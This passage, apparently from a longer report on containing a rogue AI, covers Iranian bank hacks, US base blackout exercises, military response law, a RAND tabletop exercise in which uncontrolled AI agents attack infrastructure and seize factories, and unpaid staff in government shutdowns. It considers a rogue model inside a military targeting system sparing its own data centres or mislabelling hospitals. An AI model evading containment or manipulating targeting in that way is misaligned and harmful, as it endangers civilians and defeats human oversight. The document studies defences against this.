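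A second bank, Pasargad, lost its systems at about the same time but restored limited services a day earlier. It had already installed Dotin's portable data centre, which fits in a suitcase and can process card payments for short periods without the main network. Amouzegar's company sells this product, so he had a reason to praise it. Report (2025) carried a 19 June Iranian statement that Pasargad was working again but the other bank was not, which supports his order of events. His date for the full recovery is less certain, because Iran International's *Banking disruptions persist in Iran after cyberattacks target Sepah, Pasargad* described both banks as still struggling after that date.

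Missile launches are the easiest military activity for outsiders to count. The daily figures come from *Iranian Ballistic Missile Estimates* (Cicurel, 2025), published by JINSA, a Washington group that favours close military ties with Israel.

| Date in June 2025 | Missiles fired at Israel | Bank Sepah |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 37 | Hackers claim the attack |
| 18 | 31 | Down |
| 19 | 50 | Down |
| 20 | 26 | Basic card payments return |
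| 21 | 5 | Partly working |
| 22 | 27 | Partly working |
| 23 | 9 | Partly working |
| 24 | 16 | Partly working; ceasefire |

Iran fired an average of 39 missiles a day from 17 to 19 June and 17 a day over the next five days. This fall came after card payments had started working again, which is evidence against the bank's failure having caused it. Cicurel attributes the fall to Israeli attacks on missile launchers, and had forecast it on 16 June, the day before the hack. The Israeli military counted about 350 Iranian launchers before the war and 100 at the end. Israeli officers also thought that Iran was struggling to coordinate large attacks, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, June 18, 2025, Evening Edition* (2025).

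The war ended a week after the hack, so it can't show much about military pay. Soldiers on monthly wages may not have missed a payday, and anyone who did would have had little time to run out of food or lose patience. The Record could not verify claims that people were having trouble receiving their salaries. Missile crews are also a small, closely supervised group under attack, and may behave differently from a conscript guarding a warehouse. The case shows little more than that a force could keep launching missiles for a few days without its bank.

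The 2026 war lasted longer. On 11 March a missile destroyed Bank Sepah's digital security centre in Tehran while the bank was processing military salaries, according to Iran International's *Missile hit Sepah Bank digital security center in Tehran* (2026). The bank's services were already in their second day of disruption, so the missile cannot have caused all of the disruption. According to figures in This is Beirut, Iranian launches fell steeply in the first days of the war, before the strike on the bank, and then held at 10 to 20 a day for weeks.

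Other units may have been less reliable. Iran International's *Pay delays hit Iran security units as morale declines* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that some members of police special units refused duties after their pay arrived late for the third time that year. The outlet opposes the Iranian government, and the earlier delays mean the strike was at most part of the reason.

Cash would have been a poor fallback, because a central bank can't pay every soldier a month's wages in notes it hasn't printed. *Iran issues its largest-ever currency denomination* (Ma, 2026) quotes a former US Treasury official who said that banks had been running out of notes daily since January and were informally limiting withdrawals to between $18 and $30 a day. The official works for FDD, which campaigns for pressure on Iran.

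### Turning off the power to American bases

The United States tests its military bases by disconnecting them from the public grid. *Power-outage exercises strengthen the resilience of US bases* (MIT News) reports that the programme, which staff at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory help to run, had covered 33 bases and affected more than 800,000 people. The law now requires the army, navy and air force departments each to hold at least five such exercises a year through fiscal year 2032, according to *USACE Black Start Exercise Brings Light to Readiness* (Gest, 2025).

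The exercises have found faults that routine checks missed. At some bases, staff had tested generators every month by running them for a few minutes without disconnecting the building from the grid, so nobody knew which rooms the generator really powered. Other problems appeared only after the power went off:

- Old backup batteries failed, and a communications room lost power, taking telephones and computers with it.
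- Generators stopped because nobody had serviced or refuelled them.
- Computer rooms overheated because their air conditioning was not on the emergency circuit.
- Vehicles could not get petrol.
- Childcare centres closed, so some soldiers had to leave work to collect their children.

An army review of its early energy resilience tests found that some critical systems failed to start or stopped within an hour (Beehler and Surash, 2020, *Cutting the Cord to Test Energy Resilience*). This matters for any plan that relies on the armed forces when all civilian systems have failed, because a base that loses its telephones in the first hour may not receive requests for help.

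Preparation makes a large difference. After an ice storm in 2009 left Fort Knox in Kentucky without power for ten days, its commanders worked with the local utility to install their own generating system. In October 2019 the base ran without outside power for two hours. The next month two real faults cut off part of the base, and the system worked as designed.

The US air force held its longest power-outage exercise on 11 March 2025 at Joint Base Langley-Eustis in Virginia. It lasted 24 hours, long enough for staff to refuel the generators at Langley, which rarely happens in these tests. *Powering Through the Dark* (Broughton, 2025) reports that F-22 fighters took off about eight hours in. An army engineer who helped to plan the exercise asked how families would get cash in a longer outage, when card terminals and cash machines had stopped working.

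Most of the tests are shorter than the outages that make up most of the outage time. The exercise at Fort Stewart in Georgia on 8 April 2026 had to show that the base could get through an eight-hour outage. Staff had practised for over a year and knew the month in advance but not the day (Steber (2026), in *Fort Stewart-Hunter Army Airfield goes dark for Black Start*). Beehler and Surash counted more than 1,100 outages at army installations in one year, totalling 22,082 hours, or about 20 hours each. Outages of eight hours or more accounted for over 90% of that time.

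The exercises also cut off only the electricity. Off-base banks, fuel companies and mobile networks kept working, so a base that passed might still have trouble if those failed too.

Beehler and Surash, then senior army officials, wrote that bases get their power and water from outside utilities, with rare exceptions. For *The Hidden Security Challenge*, Santos (2026) interviewed 26 people in defence, energy and government. She found that staff seldom check backup generators and that staff at some bases don't know what to do in an outage. She also found that officers are reluctant to admit such gaps, partly because an enemy might learn of them. If she is right, published accounts probably leave out some faults.

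The law requires the power supply for each base's critical missions to be available 99.9% of the time by the end of 2030, which allows less than nine hours without power a year. If the backup failed, an average outage from the army's count would use up more than two years' allowance.

### What a commander may do before anyone approves

If the telephones are dead and a sheriff drives to the nearest US army base for help, the base commander doesn't have to reach Washington before responding. Under *DoDD 3025.18* (2010), the Department of Defense directive on military help to civilian authorities, officers have "immediate response authority" when a civil authority asks for assistance. Hixson (2025), a legal adviser in the US Marines, explains that they may act to save lives, prevent suffering or limit great property damage if conditions are serious and there is no time to get approval.

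The commander must tell headquarters as soon as possible and review the need for help within 72 hours. The Pentagon may ask the sheriff's county to pay, but an officer must not delay or refuse help because the county can't promise to pay. This is one of the few official procedures that already account for a payments failure.

However, immediate response authority doesn't let soldiers force civilians to do anything. They could lend a hospital a generator, carry police officers to a data centre, or open a breaker for an owner who wanted the machines off, but they couldn't push past an owner who refused. The directive has a separate emergency authority for using force, but it concerns large, unexpected civil disturbances that local authorities can't control, when nobody can get the president's permission in time. It is unlikely to cover a data centre where there is no disturbance.

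These limits come from the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878, which bars federal troops from enforcing the law unless Congress or the Constitution expressly allows it. HSToday's *Supreme Court Blocks National Guard Deployment to Chicago* explains that the Act does not cover National Guard troops under a governor's command, but does cover them once the president takes them into federal service.

| Troops | Who can send them | Whether they may compel civilians |
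|---|---|---|
| Nearby federal unit under immediate response authority | Its commander, if a civil authority asks | No |
| National Guard under state command | The governor | Yes, within state law |
| Federal troops under the Insurrection Act | The president | Yes |

In December 2025, the Supreme Court also narrowed the president's power to take over the National Guard, in *Trump v. Illinois*. A statute lets him do so if he can't execute federal law with the "regular forces". The court read this to mean the regular military, so he would first have to identify a legal power to use soldiers to enforce the law and then show that they couldn't do it, according to Executive Functions' *Thoughts on the Interim Order in Trump v. Illinois*. Stanford Law School's *Redefining Executive Force After Trump v. Illinois* (2026) warns that this may push presidents towards the Insurrection Act, which is an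 exception to the Posse Comitatus Act. Just Security notes that a president might also claim an inherent constitutional power.

Congress wrote the Insurrection Act with people in mind. The president must first order the insurgents to disperse and go home, which makes sense for people guarding the AI's machines but not for a program. If nobody were guarding the machines, government lawyers would have to argue that the AI's hacking amounted to another situation the act covers, such as an obstruction that makes federal law impossible to enforce in the normal way. Croner (2026) expects that courts will have to decide what the act's terms mean, and they would probably do so long after the soldiers had arrived.

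The governor may therefore be the most useful person to reach. State troops can enforce the law, many live near the sites they would guard, and a governor can give the order in person.

### Rehearsing the decision

RAND's National Security Council exercise, "Robot Insurgency", dealt with the step before any troops move. Smith and colleagues ran it four times over two months from spring 2025, with 50 participants in all. Seventeen were current or former US officials, seven of them at the most senior level, and the rest were analysts. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation.

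In the first half, the participants learned of a huge cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. The second half was set a week later, when intelligence officials knew that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world and taking over factories.

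The participants wanted to know first who was behind the attack, because the best responses to different attackers were incompatible.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured |
|---|---|
| China | Treat it as an act of war and prepare for a move against Taiwan |
| Terrorists | Build a broad coalition, preferably including China |
| A rogue AI | Work with China at once to lock down networks |

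If the United States sent its fleet towards Taiwan, China would be unlikely to agree the next day to a joint shutdown of computer networks. A wrong guess could therefore remove the best chance of containing the AI, and could also start a war.

Participants found some actions that made sense whoever was responsible. These included strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots. Isolating a data centre is reversible, so it is a good choice for officials who are still unsure. In the second half, participants discussed counterattacks ranging from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, but they didn't know which would work.

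They also disagreed about whether ordinary citizens should help by destroying machines that might be dangerous. Some feared that people would wreck equipment needed for the recovery.

The exercise is better evidence of what experienced officials would ask for than of what would happen. The organisers made a rogue AI the attacker and told the participants so after a week. A real council might wait longer to learn who was responsible, or be given a confident wrong answer. OpenAI was slow to recognise its own agents in the Hugging Face attack even though it had the records. The participants saw that the government would depend on information from the companies whose networks were affected. The president may need those companies' customer records to decide what to order, even though the army can pass the order down the ranks without them.

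The exercise also left the participants' own communications intact. They could all hear the briefing and talk to each other, even though the scenario implied that communications would be worse. Only one of the four groups pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, and that they would need a trusted channel to coordinate with companies and allies. The other groups planned large joint operations without discussing how they would communicate.

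### Commercial AI in the targeting system

A military command can be independent of civilian offices and still use a civilian company's AI. In the war on Iran that began on 28 February 2026, the US military used Maven, the software company Palantir's system for helping staff find and choose targets. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time, according to a June 2026 article in The Next Web. In the same article, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision.

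If the military went on using Claude after labelling Anthropic a supply chain risk, the model was probably hard to replace quickly.

This creates a risk that code tables and military radios don't address. If the rogue AI were a version of the model inside the targeting system, officers would have to consider whether the system might leave the AI's data centres off the target list, or label a hospital as one of them. Having a human approve each target is a safeguard only if that person has time to check the target against another source. At 1,000 targets a day, one officer working around the clock would have less than a minute and a half for each.

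Switching the model off would be the cautious choice, but the staff would have to go back to maps, photographs and telephone calls. This would make little difference for a single data centre, because soldiers need only its address and a plan of the building. It would be a much greater loss if the rogue AI were running in hundreds of places and moving between them, since people working by hand might find each site only after the AI had left.

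## How long people work without pay in US government shutdowns

Most of the people needed to contain an AI are civilians who depend on their wages. Guards, electricians and dispatchers might have to keep coming to work for weeks after the machines were off. The war in which hackers attacked Iran's Bank Sepah ended too soon to show how long people tolerate missing wages, and Nevada paid its staff on time. The best evidence comes from US government shutdowns, when Congress failed to agree on a budget and the law kept hundreds of thousands of people at work without pay.

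When Congress doesn't renew an agency's funding, the agency sends home everyone whose work can wait. People who protect life or property must keep working, and the agency can't pay them until Congress provides funding. Americans call this a government shutdown, but the official term, "funding lapse", avoids confusion with shutting down a machine.

| | 2018–19 | Autumn 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
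| Dates | 22 December to 25 January | 1 October to 12 November | 14 February to 30 April |
| Full days | 34 | 42 | 75 |
| Scope | About a quarter of the government | The whole government | Department of Homeland Security |
| Worked unpaid | Airport screeners, air traffic controllers, border officers, Coast Guard | Screeners, controllers | Screeners until late March, civilian staff of the Coast Guard |
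| First full payday missed | 11 January (day 21) | 28 October, for controllers (day 28) | 13 March, for screeners (day 28) |
| First service cut | A terminal at Miami airport (day 22) | Burbank's control tower (day 6) | Global Entry, an express lane at the border (day 9) |

The lengths come from the Congressional Research Service (2026), which counts only full days, so newspapers usually give a figure one day higher.

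### Who got paid anyway

Soldiers have mostly been paid during shutdowns. Congress had already funded the Department of Defense before the 2018–19 shutdown. It had not done so in October 2025, so the Pentagon used about $8 billion of unspent research money to cover the mid-month payday. Border and immigration officers and the Coast Guard's military members were paid in both later lapses from a large fund that Congress created for border security in 2025, according to Congressional Research Service's *Lapses in DHS Appropriations* (2026). A government can therefore choose whom to keep paying as long as its banks still work.

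Unlike the other armed forces, the Coast Guard missed a payday in the 2019 shutdown, because it belongs to Homeland Security. Its members were paid on 31 December but not on 15 January. The commandant thought this was the first time a US armed force had gone unpaid in a lapse, though *For First Time in Recent History, a US Military Service Is Working* (2019) notes that the army went unpaid for a period in 1877. Some families received charity money through the Red Cross. The case shows only that a military force can keep working through one missed payday, because the lapse ended ten days later and military members can't resign or call in sick as easily as civilians can.

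### When screeners stopped coming

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) has about 50,000 people screening airport passengers and counts how many miss work without notice. The table gives the highest national absence rate reported each week.

| Week of the lapse | 2018–19 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | A rise, with "minimal impact" | 9%, during a blizzard |
| 3 | 5% | 8% |
| 4 | 7.7% | 7% |
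| 5 | 10% | No figure |
| 6 | Lapse over | 12.4% |
| 7 | | 10.6%, as back pay began to arrive |

On the same days a year before the 2019 shutdown, the absence rate was mostly around 3%. The normal rate in 2026 is less certain. CBS News' *TSA absences double during shutdown, 300 officers quit* gives about 2%, from internal data, but McNeill (2026), in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps*, told Congress it was 4%. She was running the agency and wanted Congress to restore its funding, so she may have had a reason to overstate the rise in absences, but a higher normal rate makes the rise look smaller. For autumn 2025, McNeill (2026), in *Oversight Hearing*, gives no absence rates but reports that about 1,110 screeners left in October and November, over 25% more than a year before.

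Even on the worst day for absences, almost nine in ten screeners came to work. On a Sunday in January 2019 when 10% of screeners, more than 3,000 people, were absent, only 6.9% of passengers waited 15 minutes or longer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *10% of TSA airport screeners skipped work Sunday* (2019). The TSA sent extra screeners to the airports that needed them and closed a few checkpoints.

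Absence rates at individual airports can be well above the national average. At Houston's Hobby airport, 53% of screeners missed work on 8 March 2026, day 23 of that lapse, and passengers waited more than three hours. This was five days before the first full missed payday. In 2019, by contrast, Bloomberg's *TSA Agents Make It Clear* (2019) linked the sharpest rise in absences to the payday that screeners had just missed. Screeners in 2026 had been through a 42-day lapse the previous autumn and a three-day one at the start of February, and some were still paying off the resulting debts. People probably work unpaid for less time if they have recently had to do so before.

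In the invented example at the start, data centre staff were assumed to work unpaid for three weeks. The Miami and Houston cases suggest that this is about right for a badly affected site and too pessimistic for the average one. But in those cases, most of the three weeks passed before anyone had missed a full payday. If a payments failure began the day before payday, staff would miss a full payday on day two.

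### Controllers, and teams with nobody to spare

Burbank's control tower, near Los Angeles, closed for almost six hours on 6 October 2025, less than a week into the lapse and before controllers had missed any pay. The country was already short of about 3,000 controllers, according to Castanet's *The government shutdown is putting a renewed spotlight on the cracks*, an Associated Press report, so a few absences were enough to disrupt the tower. Burbank was so understaffed that it might have closed on a bad day in any month, so the closure doesn't show that controllers stop coming to work after six days.

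In the 2019 shutdown, air traffic controllers kept working without pay until day 35. That morning, six of the 13 due to work in the Washington area called in sick, according to *Flights delayed in New York and Florida* (Youn and Theodorou, 2019). The aviation authorities briefly stopped all flights into New York's LaGuardia airport, and hours later the president and Congress agreed to reopen the government. The controllers' union denied organising the absences.

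The FAA responded to the 2025 absences by reducing the workload. From 7 November, it required airlines to cut flights at 40 busy airports by up to 6%. A team guarding a switched-off data centre can't reduce its workload this way, because someone has to guard the entrance every night.

Suppose that a shift consists of three people, two of whom are enough to keep the site secure, and that containment lasts five weeks with three shifts a day, or 105 shifts. If each person is absent with probability *a*, the chance that at least two are missing is

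3a²(1 − a) + a³

McNeill gave the rates below for screeners before the 2026 lapse, nationally in late March, and at some of the worst airports.

| Absence rate | Shifts with fewer than two people | Shifts with anyone missing |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.5 | 12 |
| 11% | 3.5 | 31 |
| 50% | 52.5 | 92 |

At an absence rate of 11%, which most passengers in 2019 would hardly have noticed, the site would be poorly guarded three or four times. If only one person on each shift knew how to keep the generators from starting, that person would be absent for about 12 of the 105 shifts. The calculation also assumes that absences are independent, but a single event can keep many people at home. During the blizzard of 23 February 2026, 77% of screeners at New York's JFK airport were absent, and a petrol shortage could similarly keep a whole shift away.

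Immigration officers, who were still being paid, helped at the worst-hit airports. Police could similarly replace guards at a data centre, but couldn't easily replace an electrician. Even a new airport screener needs four to six months of training.

### What brought them back

Many absent staff wanted to work but couldn't afford to get there. Pasqual Contreras, a screener and union official in Phoenix, ran out of petrol money for his two-hour round trip. He told CBS News (*TSA officer absence levels still elevated at some airports*) that when his back pay arrived on 30 March 2026, he filled up his cars and planned to return to work the next day. Controllers gave similar reasons in 2025, including the cost of child care, and some had taken second jobs. An employer could meet some of these needs without paying wages by providing a bus, meals, beds and child care.

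A believable promise of pay may also help keep people at work. The FAA counts "staffing triggers", which are alerts that a facility has too few controllers. These fell from a peak of 81 to four by 12 November 2025, according to Mahomet Daily, when Congress was about to end the shutdown but back pay had not arrived. President Trump had also proposed $10,000 bonuses for controllers who had never missed a day and threatened to dock the pay of those who had, so the fall can't be attributed to the promise of back pay alone.

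### The staff who had to stay at home

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends the government's civilian networks, would be one of the first agencies to call in an AI emergency. It planned to keep 888 of its 2,341 employees (38%) at work in February 2026 (Gottumukkala, 2026, *Oversight Hearing*). The law didn't allow the other 1,453 to work, even if they were willing.

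The CISA staff who remained at work could run the round-the-clock operations centre and respond to imminent threats, but they largely stopped planning, and exercises suffered too. A funding lapse therefore harms an emergency response mostly by disrupting preparation. CISA could probably justify recalling people once an emergency had begun. Homeland Security recalled some of its staff during a lapse in 2013, partly to prepare for disasters. But if telephones and logins were down, someone would have to go to people's homes to recall all 1,453 of them.

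### How long suppliers wait

A force needs more than wages to keep working. In 2026 the Coast Guard paid its military members but not its bills. Admiral Thomas Allan, who testified alongside McNeill on 25 March, warned that suppliers might soon refuse to deliver fuel and that utilities might cut off bases. The service also risked losing satellite links it used for command. Crews were charging official travel to government cards and could not be reimbursed, although the card company had agreed to wait for payment, according to DHS (2026).

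By then the Coast Guard had run up $200 million in debts it couldn't pay. By the end of April it owed more than $300 million, and some housing and duty stations had lost utility services, according to press reports collected by the Senate Republican Leader's office, which blamed Democrats for the lapse. Some suppliers stopped waiting to be paid between the sixth and the eleventh week, even though hardly anyone doubted that the US government would eventually pay.

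### When people have money but can't spend it

During shutdowns, unpaid federal workers expected back pay and could still use credit cards, borrow from banks and accept gift cards from strangers. In a payments failure, a technician might have a month's wages in the bank and be unable to buy petrol. If her commute uses two gallons a day and she has six in the tank, she can come to work for three more days. She also needs to buy food for her children, and her relatives can't lend her money if their cards don't work either.

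Some pressures to stop working would be weaker than in a shutdown. Landlords would have trouble evicting people for missing rent that nobody could transfer, and a second job wouldn't help if it couldn't pay either. People may also tolerate more in a visible emergency than in a budget dispute. It is hard to say how much these things would help, but they wouldn't let people buy fuel, so people would probably keep working for less time than in the shutdowns, perhaps days if they drive a long way.

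Some governments advise households to keep cash in case electronic payments fail. Sweden, where people rarely use cash, sent a brochure on crisis and war to every household in late 2024. It advises people to have several ways to pay and to keep enough cash for at least a week, in different denominations. The Dutch central bank advises keeping €70 for each adult and €30 for each child to cover three days. Cash helps only if shops can open their tills and petrol stations can power their pumps.

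Even the Swedish advice covers only the first of the five weeks in the example above. A data centre or electricity company could cover more of that time by storing food and petrol for its staff on site, along with enough banknotes to pay each of them a small daily sum. The staff would sign for the money on paper.

### Taking and buying without cash

Governments could obtain supplies long before electronic payments existed. In a requisition, an official takes what the government needs and leaves a signed receipt, which the owner later exchanges for payment. The Hague rules of 1907 require an occupying army that can't pay cash to give a receipt and to pay as soon as possible. The US Constitution requires fair compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and an official also needs a law that authorises the taking.

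A US law dating from 1861, often called the Feed and Forage Act, lets the armed forces, including the Coast Guard, buy food, fuel, transport, accommodation and medical supplies on credit before Congress has provided the money. It does not cover wages. The Coast Guard's unpaid bills show the limit of this method, because sellers can refuse to give credit.

Both methods can use paper documents if every bank stops working. But a thief could print fake receipts, and a fuel depot's drivers will need wages or food if the failure lasts. Officials could reduce these problems by signing agreements with particular depots beforehand and leaving specimen signatures with the managers.

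Some states can also requisition labour. Sweden can require residents aged 16 to 70 to help with its defence when the government has raised the country's state of alert. An electrician under such an order would still need transport to the data centre, such as a bus running on requisitioned diesel.
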